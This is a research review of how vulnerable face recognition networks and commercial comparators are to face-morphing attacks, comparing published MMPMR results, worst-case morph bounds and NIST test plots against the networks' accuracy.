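The networks in the 2019 experiment show a similar pattern. Fitting normal curves to their published acceptance rates gives a ratio of about 0.47 for LtNet256 and 0.6 for each of the SENets. LtNet256 also accepted the most landmark morphs, so it resembles A. With only three networks, this is weak evidence at best. A low ratio can also result from a wide mated spread, which wouldn't by itself raise the threshold. The ratio also couldn't predict vulnerability to every kind of morph, because the networks' order reversed for embedding-based morphs.

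The example also assumes that morphs lie at the same angles in both comparators, which no test on ordinary photographs can check. B brings photographs of the same person about 9° closer together than A does, and it might do the same to a morph and its contributors. If the larger morph angle in B averaged 60.7° instead of 70°, B would accept 78% of the morphs, as many as A. Its FMR, its FNMR and all its scores on ordinary photographs would not change.

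### Where a network places a blended face

Statistics from normal photographs cannot determine a network's vulnerability to morphing, because they depend only on the embeddings of those photographs. Suppose two networks give identical embeddings for every normal photograph in a test collection, but one places morphs near the midpoint between the two contributors' embeddings and the other places them far from both. The networks would have the same error rates and full score distributions on that collection, but the first would be highly vulnerable and the second would resist nearly all the morphs.

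Real networks tend to give similar images similar embeddings, but the usual training does not teach them how to embed a mixture of two people. In *Vulnerability of Face Recognition to Morphing*, a summary of a doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, Kelly says the networks are vulnerable partly because developers did not train them on morphs or design them for images that contain two identities.

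The 2019 experiment also suggests that the networks' vulnerability depends on the position of real morphs. The geometry that lets about 95% of ideal morphs through on Color FERET applies to all three networks, but they accepted only 37% to 66% of the landmark morphs. The large difference between the networks therefore appears among morphs that fall short of the ideal.

### Worst-case morphs

Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2021), in *Worst-Case Morphs*, turned the ideal morph into a general way to estimate how bad an attack could become. For any two images, they define the worst-case embedding as the point whose larger distance to the two images' embeddings is as small as possible:

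$$\mathbf{z}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathbf{z}}\ \max\big[d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{p}),\, d(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{q})\big].$$

When distance is measured as an angle, this is the midpoint derived above. A tester can calculate it for many pairs of people, compare it with other photographs of them, and count how often it matches both people. The resulting MMPMR is an upper bound on vulnerability, and the tester needs only normal photographs to compute it.

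The worst case is strictly a bound on how close a morph can get to the two images it was made from. A real morph could by chance be closer than this to the live photographs, although this should matter little over many pairs. There may also be no usable image with the worst-case embedding, so the researchers tried to generate some.

One experiment used a network called MobileFaceNet and 506 pairs of portraits of similar-looking people. A second network was trained to produce pictures that looked to a human viewer like one person in the pair, but whose MobileFaceNet embeddings were close to the midpoint between the two people's embeddings. At a false match rate below 0.1%, MobileFaceNet matched every one of these pictures to both people, compared with 97.3% of landmark morphs. A picture can therefore look like one person and still have an embedding about midway between two, so a morph's appearance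 to an official is a poor guide to where a comparator will place it.

The pictures worked less well on networks that were not used to make them. After further adjustment to each picture, VGG16 accepted 43.1% and ArcFace 61.1%, compared with 63.0% and 85.4% of the landmark morphs. The theoretical bound was 100% for all three networks, so it could not distinguish between them.

Kelly, Nauta and colleagues (2023) later ran a larger test in *Worst-Case Morphs using Wasserstein ALI and Improved MIPGAN*, with eight research networks and an unnamed commercial comparator, again with an FMR below 0.1%. They used 506 image pairs from 75 pairs of similar people and made three landmark morphs for each image pair. They trained an image generator with help from MobileFaceNet, then adjusted each morph either to MobileFaceNet alone or to MobileFaceNet and one other network. All figures in the table are percentages.

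| Comparator | FNMR | Worst-case bound | Landmark morphs accepted | Generated morphs accepted, tuned to this network | Generated morphs accepted, tuned only to MobileFaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurricularFace | 0.0 | 99.0 | 45.9 | 68.3 | 8.6 |
| ElasticFace | 0.0 | 98.8 | 56.9 | 81.8 | 14.0 |
| ArcFace | 0.2 | 97.9 | 70.7 | 90.4 | 64.6 |
| MobileFaceNet | 0.5 | 97.5 | 65.7 | 96.8 | – |
| VGG16 | 7.6 | 92.0 | 36.4 | 56.2 | 35.4 |
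| PocketNet | 3.8 | 84.2 | 34.1 | 63.5 | 48.0 |
| Dlib | 5.8 | 72.3 | 45.1 | – | 27.3 |
| FaceNet | 3.4 | 71.8 | 36.8 | 58.0 | 37.6 |
| Commercial comparator | 0.0 | – | 99.8 | – | 71.4 |

Three comparators had an FNMR of 0.0%, but they accepted 45.9%, 56.9% and 99.8% of the same landmark morphs. This is close to the controlled comparison that the earlier commercial tests lacked, because the researchers set the FMR limit themselves and report the FNMR.

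Kelly and colleagues set the thresholds to make the FNMR as low as possible while keeping the FMR below 0.1%. If a comparator separates the test photographs perfectly, a range of thresholds meets that condition, and the looser ones admit more morphs. They don't state which threshold within such a range they used, so that choice may account for some of the difference in vulnerability. An FNMR of 0.0% also means only that the test was too easy to reveal any mistakes.

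On a second collection, of 102 people, the commercial comparator also accepted nearly all landmark morphs, between 97.6% and 100% of those from four programs. CurricularFace accepted between 32.7% and 55.6% of them, and ElasticFace between 38.8% and 60.4%.

### How much the bound reveals

The bound partly predicts how many landmark morphs a network accepts. The four networks with the highest bounds accepted 45.9% to 70.7% of them, and the other four accepted 34.1% to 45.1%. Within the top four, though, the expected order is nearly reversed, and CurricularFace, which has the highest bound of all eight networks, accepted the fewest landmark morphs.

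The difference between the two measures is even clearer on the second collection. VGG16's bound there was 100.0% and PocketNet's was 98.8%. But VGG16 accepted only 12.1% to 25.2% of landmark morphs, depending on the program that made them, while PocketNet accepted 51.7% to 84.7%. The bound also changed with the photographs, with Dlib's falling from 72.3% on the first collection to 16.5% on the second.

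A high bound shows that a morph could succeed against a network, and a low bound is some evidence that the network resists morphs of the photographs tested. When several networks all have bounds close to 100%, the bounds give almost no basis for choosing between them.

Kelly and colleagues also point to a trade-off between accuracy on normal images and resistance to morphs. In the table, the four research networks with the lowest FNMRs have the highest bounds and accepted the most landmark morphs. There is a geometric reason to expect this. A comparator that places two photographs of one person closer together rejects fewer mated pairs, but also brings each live photograph closer to the ideal morph, so more ideal morphs pass if the threshold is unchanged. Kelly, Spreeuwers and Veldhuis (2026), in *Find the Differences*, attribute the trade-off to the thresholds in current use and propose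 a different threshold that would limit vulnerability.

The trade-off is only a tendency. VGG16 had the highest FNMR of the eight networks, at 7.6%, but also a bound of 92.0%. The relation can also fail in the other direction, as the invented comparator B shows, because placing a person's photographs closer together may allow a tighter threshold. An operator therefore cannot rely on poor accuracy on ordinary photographs for protection, and equally accurate networks can still differ widely in their results on morphs.

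### How near generated images came, and how far they transferred

Morphs tuned to the network under attack came within one percentage point of the bound for MobileFaceNet and within eight for ArcFace, but remained about 31 points short for CurricularFace and 36 for VGG16. The latter two networks are not necessarily safer, because a better image generator might close the gap. Whenever the researchers could tune to the network, the generated morphs beat the landmark morphs.

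The results were much less consistent against networks the morphs were not tuned to. Morphs tuned only to MobileFaceNet succeeded more often than landmark morphs against just two of the eight other networks, FaceNet and PocketNet. They succeeded least often against CurricularFace (8.6%) and ElasticFace (14.0%). A tester who used only these morphs might have concluded that the last two networks were highly resistant.

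Tuning morphs to either ElasticFace or CurricularFace as well as MobileFaceNet removed most of the other network's apparent resistance. Morphs tuned to MobileFaceNet and ElasticFace succeeded against CurricularFace in 46.6% of cases, and morphs tuned to MobileFaceNet and CurricularFace succeeded against ElasticFace in 60.4%. Against the commercial comparator, the two sets succeeded in 94.6% and 95.5% of cases, compared with 71.4% for morphs tuned to MobileFaceNet alone. Kelly and colleagues note that ElasticFace and CurricularFace are newer than the other research networks and behave differently. A low success rate with one set of embedding-based morphs may therefore mean only that the attacker tuned them to the wrong kind of network.

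Absolute success rates are also hard to compare across experiments. MobileFaceNet accepted 97.3% of landmark morphs in the 2021 paper but 65.7% in the 2023 paper, although both papers used 506 image pairs from the same face collection and set the threshold by the same rule. It is therefore safer to compare networks within one of these papers than across the two.

Image generation has since improved. *On the Generation of Face Morphs by Inversion of Optimal Morph Embeddings* (Otroshi Shahreza, Colbois and Marcel, 2025) describes morphs that were generated from the same midpoint and outperformed those of earlier deep-learning methods against both known and unknown networks. The morphs remained effective after printing and scanning, and were competitive with the best landmark morphs.

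## Comparisons between published research networks

In the 2019 experiment, three networks of similar accuracy accepted very different shares of the same landmark morphs. Several other papers report a trend in which more accurate networks accept more morphs. If that trend were strict, networks of equal accuracy would accept equal shares of morphs, which would rule out the variation found in 2019. Testing for the trend requires networks that differ in accuracy, whereas testing for variation at a given level of accuracy requires networks that are similarly accurate.

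### FaceNet, ArcFace and VGG-Face

Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Face Morphing Attacks from Landmarks and Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested three published networks and two older methods. Their main source of photographs was the Face Research Lab London set (FRLL), which has sharp frontal portraits of 102 people under even lighting. They also used the FERET and FRGC collections. The OpenCV program, for example, made 1,222 landmark morphs from FRLL, 529 from FERET and 964 from FRGC.

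The researchers also made morphs with StyleGAN2, a generator of artificial portraits. It assigns a code to each of the two photographs and generates a new face from a point between the codes. This process doesn't use a face recognition network, so the morphs are not tuned to any of the networks being compared.

Sarkar, Korshunov and colleagues (2022) repeated the FRLL and FERET results in a follow-up, *Are GAN-based Morphs Threatening Face Recognition?*, and added MIPGAN-II morphs. MIPGAN-II starts from a StyleGAN2 morph and uses a comparator to adjust it towards both people. The table gives MMPMRs as percentages at an FMR of 0.1%. The last three landmark sources on FRLL are FaceMorpher, WebMorph and an existing set called AMSL.

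| Photographs and morphs | FaceNet | ArcFace | VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRLL, OpenCV | 83.3 | 59.8 | 39.7 |
| FRLL, FaceMorpher | 64.5 | 57.6 | 23.4 |
| FRLL, WebMorph | 82.7 | 60.9 | 38.2 |
| FRLL, AMSL | 89.2 | 58.0 | 65.7 |
| FRLL, StyleGAN2 | 5.9 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| FRLL, MIPGAN-II | 47.2 | 32.0 | 15.9 |
| FERET, OpenCV | 41.1 | 34.6 | 22.0 |
| FERET, FaceMorpher | 39.9 | 34.1 | 20.5 |
| FRGC, OpenCV | 6.9 | 11.9 | 5.5 |
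| FRGC, FaceMorpher | 7.0 | 12.1 | 5.1 |

Both papers conclude that more accurate comparators are more vulnerable to morphing. They take their accuracy figures from published scores on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a test on web photographs, where FaceNet scored 99.63%, ArcFace 99.53% and VGG-Face 98.95%. The standard LFW test has 6,000 pairs, so these scores correspond to about 22, 28 and 63 mistakes.

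VGG-Face is clearly the least accurate of the three networks, and it accepted the smallest share of landmark morphs in seven of the eight sets, which supports the trend. The exception is AMSL, where it accepted a larger share than ArcFace did.

FaceNet and ArcFace differ by only about six mistakes, so comparing them helps show how much vulnerability can vary between networks of similar accuracy. FaceNet accepted far more of the landmark morphs from FRLL, but ArcFace accepted more of the StyleGAN2 morphs and more of the morphs in both FRGC sets. ArcFace also accepted more of FRLL's OpenCV morphs, 73.8% against FaceNet's 72.0%, when the morph was used as the live photograph and the stored portrait was genuine.

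The large gap on FRLL is uncertain. Sarkar and colleagues set their thresholds on the same collections as the morphs, which avoids the main weakness of the 2019 experiment, but they had only 1,984 non-mated comparisons for FRLL. An FMR of 0.1% then allows about two false matches, so one unusually similar pair of people could shift a network's threshold considerably. For FERET, they had 418,439 comparisons, and FaceNet and ArcFace differ by 6.5 points on its OpenCV morphs, compared with 23.5 on FRLL.

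One older method, which compares faces using hand-designed image filters called Gabor filters, doesn't fit the trend. Deep networks have long been more accurate than methods of this kind, yet this one accepted 87.2% of the OpenCV morphs from FRLL and 66.6% of those from FERET, more than any of the three networks.

### When poor accuracy looks like resistance

LFW scores are a weak guide to how networks perform at a border gate's threshold. In *Towards minimizing efforts for Morphing Attacks*, Kessler, Raja and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy on the photo collection from which they made their morphs. At an FMR of 0.1%, MagFace wrongly rejected 0.4% of mated pairs, ArcFace 5.1% and DeepFace 78.4%. VGG-Face wrongly rejected 31.8%, although it scores nearly 99% on LFW.

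MagFace was more vulnerable than ArcFace in this study, and both were more vulnerable than the two inaccurate networks. Kessler and colleagues conclude that vulnerability rises with accuracy, and the two commercial products they tested fit this pattern.

Some of this trend follows from how often each network accepts genuine pairs. DeepFace accepted only 21.6% of them. If a morph matched each contributor as often as a real photograph of that person does, and the two matches were independent, DeepFace would accept about 5% of morphs as both people, and MagFace about 99%. DeepFace would resist morphs only because it rejects most genuine pairs as well.

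Kessler and colleagues therefore also use a measure that adds the FNMR to the MMPMR. A comparator that rejects everybody scores 1, and so does one that accepts every genuine traveller and every morph. A comparator gets a low score only if it rarely rejects genuine travellers and rarely accepts morphs. The ISO standard on attacks against biometric systems now includes a version of this measure, called RIAPAR.

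Even in early tests, accurate networks were not always highly vulnerable. In *CNNs under attack*, Wandzik, Vicente-Garcia and colleagues (2017) trained a network that accepted 99.96% of mated pairs at an FMR of 0.04%. It matched only 1.13% of 7,260 morphs to both of the people blended in them. The morphs included uneven blends, which often fail, so this rate is not comparable with later rates.

### The same morphs in another laboratory

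*Leveraging Diffusion For Strong and High Quality Face Morphing Attacks* (2023) describes a new test of the morphs made by Sarkar and colleagues. The test used FaceNet, a SENet from the VGGFace2 project and a 100-layer ArcFace trained on 17 million images of about 360,000 people. At an FMR of 0.1%, FaceNet accepted 17.3% of the OpenCV morphs from FRLL, the SENet 40.9% and ArcFace 47.7%. FaceNet was the least vulnerable of the three, although it had been the most vulnerable network in the earlier test.

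The networks were different versions from before, and the researchers also prepared the images differently. In their main test, they resized and cropped each picture without first locating the face. A separate experiment with FaceNet shows that cropping can matter a lot. When they cropped tightly around the face, FaceNet accepted 76.2% of single comparisons between an FRLL morph made with OpenCV and a contributor. It accepted 48.4% with a wider margin, which included more of the morphs' flaws around the hair and neck.

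The choice of landmark-based morphing program can change which network appears more vulnerable. On FERET, ArcFace accepted 4.6% of OpenCV morphs but 60.7% of FaceMorpher morphs of the same pairs of people, while the SENet accepted about 11% of each. Testing with only one program would have given a misleading estimate of ArcFace's vulnerability.

The study also compared the networks at thresholds that rejected 1% of mated pairs (an FNMR of 1%). At these thresholds, ArcFace accepted none of the single comparisons with FaceMorpher morphs from FERET, while FaceNet accepted 5.1% and the SENet 32.7%. ArcFace was therefore the least vulnerable of the three to these morphs at an equal FNMR, although it was the most vulnerable at an equal FMR.

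A likely explanation is that ArcFace leaves a wide gap between the scores of mated and non-mated pairs, and the morphs have scores within it. A threshold set by FMR lies at the non-mated end of the gap and accepts the morphs, while one set by FNMR lies at the mated end and rejects them. If so, the trend is partly a result of how operators set thresholds, since the more accurate network was better at telling these morphs from genuine photographs.

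### Three networks that differ mainly in their loss function

Ibsen, Gonzalez-Soler and colleagues made the closest thing to a controlled comparison in *TetraLoss* (2024). They mainly wanted to make networks more resistant to morphs, but they first tested unaltered 50-layer and 100-layer versions of ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace. The three had the same architecture and training photographs, and differed mainly in the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

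The thresholds were set with more than two million non-mated comparisons on FRGC, the collection that supplied the test morphs. All six networks had an FNMR close to zero, so RIAPAR here is almost entirely the share of attacks that succeeded. At an FMR of 0.1%, RIAPAR was 76% for ArcFace, 75% for MagFace and 77% for AdaFace in the 100-layer versions, and 76%, 71% and 76% respectively in the 50-layer versions.

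These networks were about equally accurate on the test photographs and about equally vulnerable. Their vulnerability differed by at most six points, far less than the 29 points in the 2019 experiment, and there was no upper limit near 76% that could have masked a larger difference. At an FMR of 0.001%, the rates for the 100-layer networks fell to between 25% and 32%, a range of seven points. Accurate networks therefore do not always differ widely in vulnerability, at least when they share an architecture and training data.

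Ibsen and colleagues describe a "morphing attack paradox", in which networks become more vulnerable to morphing as their error rates on genuine pairs fall. The unaltered networks in their study are too similar in accuracy to test this.

### Diffusion morphs and smaller networks

In *MorDIFF*, Damer, Fang and colleagues (2023) compared two large networks, ElasticFace and CurricularFace, with two small ones for portable devices, MixFaceNet and PocketNet. They introduced morphs made by a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in steps. They also tested landmark morphs and two versions of MIPGAN. All the morphs combined look-alikes that the researchers had chosen from FRLL using ElasticFace.

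The table gives accuracy on LFW and on AgeDB-30, a test with large age gaps between photographs, followed by MMPMRs at an FMR of 0.1%. All figures are percentages.

| | ElasticFace | CurricularFace | MixFaceNet | PocketNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW accuracy | 99.80 | 99.80 | 99.60 | 99.58 |
| AgeDB-30 accuracy | 98.35 | 98.32 | 96.63 | 97.17 |
| OpenCV | 98.0 | 98.6 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| FaceMorpher | 91.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
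| WebMorph | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| MIPGAN-I | 84.5 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| MIPGAN-II | 77.8 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 85.7 |
| MorDIFF | 94.8 | 96.8 | 95.8 | 94.9 |

Damer and colleagues write that the larger, slightly more accurate networks were more vulnerable to every type of morph. At this threshold, their figures support that only for OpenCV morphs. PocketNet accepted the most FaceMorpher and MIPGAN morphs, and ElasticFace, one of the two most accurate networks, accepted the fewest of both. The pattern may also fail in an earlier test by Kelly and colleagues, where MobileFaceNet, a compact network, accepted 96.3% of MIPGAN-I morphs and ArcFace accepted 66.3%.

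ElasticFace and CurricularFace are almost equal in accuracy, so comparing them is a fair test of how much vulnerability varies between equally accurate networks. CurricularFace was more vulnerable in every row, by 5.4 points on MIPGAN-II morphs and by less than one point on OpenCV morphs. In the 2023 test by Kelly, Nauta and colleagues, however, it accepted fewer landmark morphs than ElasticFace, so which of the two is more vulnerable differs between studies.

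### The 2026 results and the ceiling

*Printed and Scanned*, from October 2026, updates the comparison with CurricularFace, ElasticFace, MagFace and ArcFace. The researchers used the same types of morph, both as digital files and as photo-paper prints scanned at 300 or 600 dots per inch (dpi). The table gives MMPMRs in per cent at an FMR of 0.1%, with the 600-dpi scans on the right.

| Morphs | Digital: CurricularFace | ElasticFace | MagFace | ArcFace | Scanned: CurricularFace | ElasticFace | MagFace | ArcFace |
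|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 98.6 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 99.5 | 98.8 |
| FaceMorpher | 91.3 | 91.3 | 91.1 | 89.8 | 93.4 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 93.9 |
| WebMorph | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| MIPGAN-I | 89.0 | 84.5 | 83.5 | 77.0 | 86.2 | 89.6 | 94.3 | 90.2 |
| MIPGAN-II | 83.2 | 77.8 | 76.6 | 70.8 | 81.2 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| MorDIFF | 98.6 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

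The digital results for ElasticFace are identical to those in *MorDIFF*, but those for CurricularFace differ in three places. The largest difference is on FaceMorpher morphs, where *MorDIFF* reports 93.5% and the later paper reports 91.3%. On diffusion morphs, *MorDIFF* reports 96.8% and the later paper reports 98.6%. Using the *MorDIFF* figures would increase the spread from 1.5 to 3.7 points on FaceMorpher morphs and reduce it from 6.3 to 4.5 points on diffusion morphs.

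On digital landmark morphs, the spread has shrunk to three points or less. Much of this is because every network accepts nearly all the morphs, which leaves little room for them to differ. Loosening the threshold had the same effect on digital MIPGAN-II morphs. The spread among the four networks was 12.4 points at an FMR of 0.1%, but only 2.3 points at 1%, where they accepted between 93.0% and 95.3% of the morphs.

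Counting failed attacks also makes differences between networks easier to see when nearly all attacks succeed. ArcFace rejected 4.4% of the digital OpenCV morphs, about three times as many as CurricularFace, which rejected 1.4%. But an agency would gain little by choosing ArcFace on this basis, since more than 95% of these attacks would still succeed.

Printing and scanning also changed the order of the networks, which the ceiling does not explain. CurricularFace was the most vulnerable network to digital MIPGAN morphs, but when the same morphs were printed and scanned at 600 dots per inch, it was the least vulnerable and MagFace was the most. At 300 dots per inch, the networks accepted between 82.6% and 84.0% of MIPGAN-II morphs, so they differed little even though their rates were well below 100%. An agency that receives photographs on paper may therefore learn little from differences between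 networks on digital files.

*Greedy-DiM* (2024) shows the most extreme ceiling effect. Its strongest diffusion morphs succeeded in every case against AdaFace, ArcFace and ElasticFace at an FMR of 0.1%, so they cannot be used to rank the three networks. MIPGAN-I morphs succeeded in 72.2% of cases against AdaFace, 77.5% against ArcFace and 66.5% against ElasticFace. ArcFace was the most vulnerable to these morphs, but it accepted the fewest landmark morphs from all three programs.

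The study also counted how many networks each morph fooled. Of the MIPGAN-I morphs, 85.1% succeeded against at least one network but only 58.7% against all three, so the result depended on the network for about a quarter of them. The networks' MMPMRs differ by at most 11 percentage points, so comparing them misses much of this disagreement. The result depended on the network for less than 3% of WebMorph's landmark morphs.

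### Borrowed thresholds and small samples

ElasticFace accepted 66.5% of MIPGAN-I morphs in *Greedy-DiM* and 84.5% in *Printed and Scanned*, although both studies drew these morphs from the same public benchmark. ArcFace's rates were almost the same, at 77.5% and 77.0%, so ArcFace was more vulnerable than ElasticFace in the first study and less vulnerable in the second. A network's name is evidently not enough to predict its vulnerability, which also depends on the network's version, how the faces are cropped, which morphs are selected and the threshold.

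*Printed and Scanned* set its thresholds on web photographs from LFW but tested morphs made from studio portraits, so its thresholds are open to the same doubt as those in the 2019 experiment. LFW's standard test also has only 3,000 non-mated pairs, so a threshold set on those alone would depend on about three false matches. The study reports no FNMRs for its four networks on the FRLL portraits, so it is also uncertain whether the networks are equally accurate.

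Most of these comparisons also change the architecture, training data and loss function together, so they cannot show what caused a difference. Ibsen and colleagues came closest to isolating one factor, and found that the loss function had little effect. *MorFacing* (Medvedev and Gonçalves, 2024) proposes a benchmark for estimating how robust face recognition is to morphs, which could at least give researchers a common test.

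Another problem for the trend is the small number of networks. Even if accuracy had no bearing on vulnerability, three networks would rank in the same order on both measures one time in six. Sarkar and colleagues compared three deep networks, and Kessler and colleagues compared four published ones, two of which were too inaccurate for use at a border. The trend is plausible when a very weak network is compared with a strong one, but these studies give no consistent ranking among accurate networks.

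## Government tests of commercial algorithms

Each study of published networks compared only a few of them, and each laboratory chose its own photographs, cropping and thresholds. NIST avoids much of this variation by running every submitted algorithm itself under the same rules. It plots each algorithm's vulnerability to morphs against its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

*NIST Symposium*, a May 2024 tutorial by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reports that every modern algorithm NIST has tested is vulnerable to morphs, as are the comparators that other parts of the US government have tested in operational use. It also cites more than 40 morphing cases in Slovenia since 2020 and over 1,000 across the EU. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics, but measures are improving* (2022) describes a talk by Matjaž Torkar of Slovenia's interior ministry about several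 passengers on one flight in 2020 who carried morphed passports. They had already passed automated gates when a Polish border guard caught one of them.

### How to read the plot

NIST's *FATE MORPH* page, whose results date from January 2026, plots each algorithm as a point, with its FNMR on ordinary photographs on the horizontal axis and its MMPMR on the vertical axis. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an FMR of 0.01%. This is ten times stricter than the 0.1% common in research, so the MMPMRs are lower than they would be at 0.1%.

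Circles mark recent entries to FRTE 1:1, NIST's general test of face comparators. Triangles mark entries to FATE MORPH, where developers try to make a comparator resist morphs. NIST includes the FRTE entries only for reference, because their developers did not necessarily design them to handle morphs.

An ideal algorithm would be in the lower left corner, with few errors and few accepted morphs. Algorithms in a narrow vertical band, such as those with an FNMR between 0.9% and 1.1%, have the same FMR and almost the same FNMR, so a buyer who saw only those two rates would consider them equivalent. The vertical distance between the lowest and highest points in the band shows how much their vulnerability differs. If accuracy determined vulnerability, all the points would lie on one curve, and those in the band would be at almost the same height.

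*FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022) presented a version of the plot in November 2022 with two logarithmic axes, which can mislead readers. Equal distances on these axes represent equal ratios, so the gap between MMPMRs of 5% and 10% looks as large as the gap between 45% and 90%. The points for algorithms with MMPMRs of 80% and 90% nearly touch, although the first algorithm rejects twice as many morphs. NIST's current page also lists both rates in a table, ordered by FNMR, so readers can compare the numbers directly.

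### Four algorithms from 2022

Most algorithms on the November 2022 plot are unlabelled dots. Ngan and colleagues give figures for four, shown here as percentages.

| Algorithm | FNMR | MMPMR |
|---|---|---|
| cybercore-002 | under 1 | 24 |
| visteam-003 | 1.2 | 39 |
| tinkoff-001 | 2.4 | 11 |
| visteam-001 | 11.2 | 4.8 |

The first and third came from developers in Japan and Russia. The two visteam algorithms came from the University of Coimbra in Portugal. NIST labels visteam-001 "morph resistant" and visteam-003 generic.

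The two algorithms closest in accuracy, cybercore-002 and visteam-003, have MMPMRs that differ by 15 points. The more accurate one, cybercore-002, accepted fewer morphs. This pair is an exception in the table, where greater accuracy otherwise goes with greater vulnerability. In the same talk, according to Biometric Update, Ngan reported that more accurate algorithms tended to be particularly vulnerable.

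The choice between cybercore-002 and tinkoff-001 is harder. If travellers' photographs resembled NIST's, tinkoff-001 would wrongly reject about 240 out of 10,000 honest travellers, and cybercore-002 fewer than 100. But tinkoff-001 would let through less than half as many morphs. An agency would have to decide whether that protection was worth the extra manual checks.

At the same rate, visteam-001 would turn away 1,120 honest travellers, which is too many for most gates. Its low accuracy only partly explains its resistance to morphs. By the same calculation as for DeepFace, visteam-001 would accept about 79% of morphs if it matched them as readily as genuine photographs. It accepted 4.8%, so it told the two apart to some extent.

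That still does not prove that designing for resistance helped, because an ordinary comparator also accepts fewer morphs if its operator tightens the threshold and tolerates more false rejections. A fair test would tighten visteam-003's threshold until it also rejected 11.2% of mated pairs, and then compare the MMPMRs. The plot doesn't allow this comparison because it has only one point for each algorithm.

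NIST selected these four algorithms, and they may not be typical. They show that algorithms of similar accuracy can differ greatly in their vulnerability to morphing, but four are too few to estimate how large the difference usually is.

### Accuracy improved, but vulnerability hardly changed

The 2022 slides also showed the FNMR and MMPMR of six developers' algorithms from 2019 to 2022. Ngan updated this comparison at a workshop of the European Association for Biometrics in May 2026. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, the new graphs covered Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Neurotechnology and ROC. Their miss rates had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. Idemia, Neurotechnology and ROC, then called Rank One, were also among the six developers in 2022.

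Rank One (now ROC) greatly improved its ordinary accuracy between 2017 and 2023. Grother and colleagues show that its FNMR at an FMR of one in a million fell from 28% to less than 0.2%. The company has stayed near the top since then. In March 2026, Biometric Update reported that its latest algorithm had the fourth-lowest FNMR in NIST's comparison of police mugshots and the fifth-lowest in a comparison of border photographs.

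So a buyer who replaced an old algorithm with a new one from the same developer would probably turn away far fewer honest travellers, but could not count on better protection against morphs. The trend is also evidence against a strict link between accuracy and vulnerability, because with such a link, so large a gain in accuracy should have made the algorithms much more vulnerable. But if the older algorithms already accepted nearly all the morphs, their MMPMRs could hardly have risen. The report of the talk does not give the rates needed to check this.

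One reason for the lack of progress may be that NIST holds the FMR fixed. A more accurate comparator can reject fewer genuine pairs at the same FMR, or run at a stricter threshold and reject as many genuine pairs as before. Only the second choice uses the improvement for security. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) tested both choices with algorithms from 2017 and 2019 and two types of morph made by an image generator. The table gives MMPMRs as percentages. The 2017 algorithm had an FNMR of 0.73% at an FMR of 0.001%, so its results apply to both comparisons.

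| Morphs | 2017 algorithm | 2019 algorithm, same FMR | 2019 algorithm, same FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 1.99 | 2.96 | 0.07 |
| Biometric | 3.88 | 2.34 | 0.00 |

At the same FMR, the newer algorithm was more vulnerable to one type of morph and less vulnerable to the other. At the same FNMR, it stopped almost every morph of both types. These morphs were weak by current standards, since even the older algorithm rejected at least 96% of them, so using the same FNMR may work less well against better morphs. But the results show how a developer's algorithms could improve for years without appearing less vulnerable to morphs on a plot with a fixed FMR.

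At the same May workshop, Annalisa Franco of the University of Bologna presented more hopeful early research using Morphing Attack Potential. It suggested that face recognition systems are getting better at resisting morphs, though the attacks are also evolving (Biometric Update, *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, 2026). The two findings need not conflict, because NIST's plot, unlike Morphing Attack Potential, treats each algorithm separately, and the two tests may have used different morphs and thresholds.

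Ngan also suggested that morphing might "naturally go away" if developers solved the problem of telling twins apart. Current comparators are poor at this. Grother and colleagues describe a case where algorithms from Idemia and Paravision both wrongly matched two close relatives, with scores that fewer than one in a million ordinary non-mated pairs would reach. A morph resembles each contributor somewhat as a twin would, so a comparator that could detect the small differences between twins might also detect those between a person and a morph. This is speculative, and it may not hold because a morph can be tuned to a comparator, while twins are real people with consistent faces.

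### What the common protocol adds

Grother and colleagues describe NIST's face tests as free, repeatable and open to developers worldwide. Developers submit finished software, and NIST runs it on photographs that it does not release, so developers cannot train an algorithm on the test images or adjust it until it scores well on them. They can do both with public collections such as FRLL and FERET, which any developer can download.

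NIST also sets the thresholds itself, whereas Ferrara and Franco used the suppliers' settings. Its plot compares all algorithms at the same measured false match rate (FMR), and NIST reports both how often each one accepts morphs and how often it rejects genuine matches. A supplier therefore cannot look resistant to morphs by recommending a strict threshold, or look accurate by recommending a loose one.

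The morph plot uses recent entries from the hundreds in NIST's general test. The companies that submitted them train on their own data, whereas many research networks share the same public training photographs. A difference that appears among so many separate products is unlikely to result from one network design.

Developers who want to show that their comparator resists morphs can enter it in a separate track. The task is the same as in the general test, but NIST reports the MMPMR alongside the FNMR and FMR, so readers can see whether a low rate of accepted morphs comes with a high rate of false rejections. *MorphGuard* (Medvedev and Gonçalves, 2025) cites this track as one sign that benchmarks are beginning to measure robustness as well as detection. NIST tests morph detectors separately, and *Considerations for Implementing Morph Detection in Operations* (Ngan and Grother) reports that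 some are now accurate enough to be useful in operation.

### What the plot leaves open

NIST cannot explain why two algorithms in the same band differ. Grother and colleagues call the networks trade secrets and treat them as black boxes. A developer may have used a different architecture, more photographs of each person or a different training method, but NIST sees only the resulting scores. Buyers can therefore use the plot to see which product accepted fewer morphs, but other developers can learn little from it about how to copy the result.

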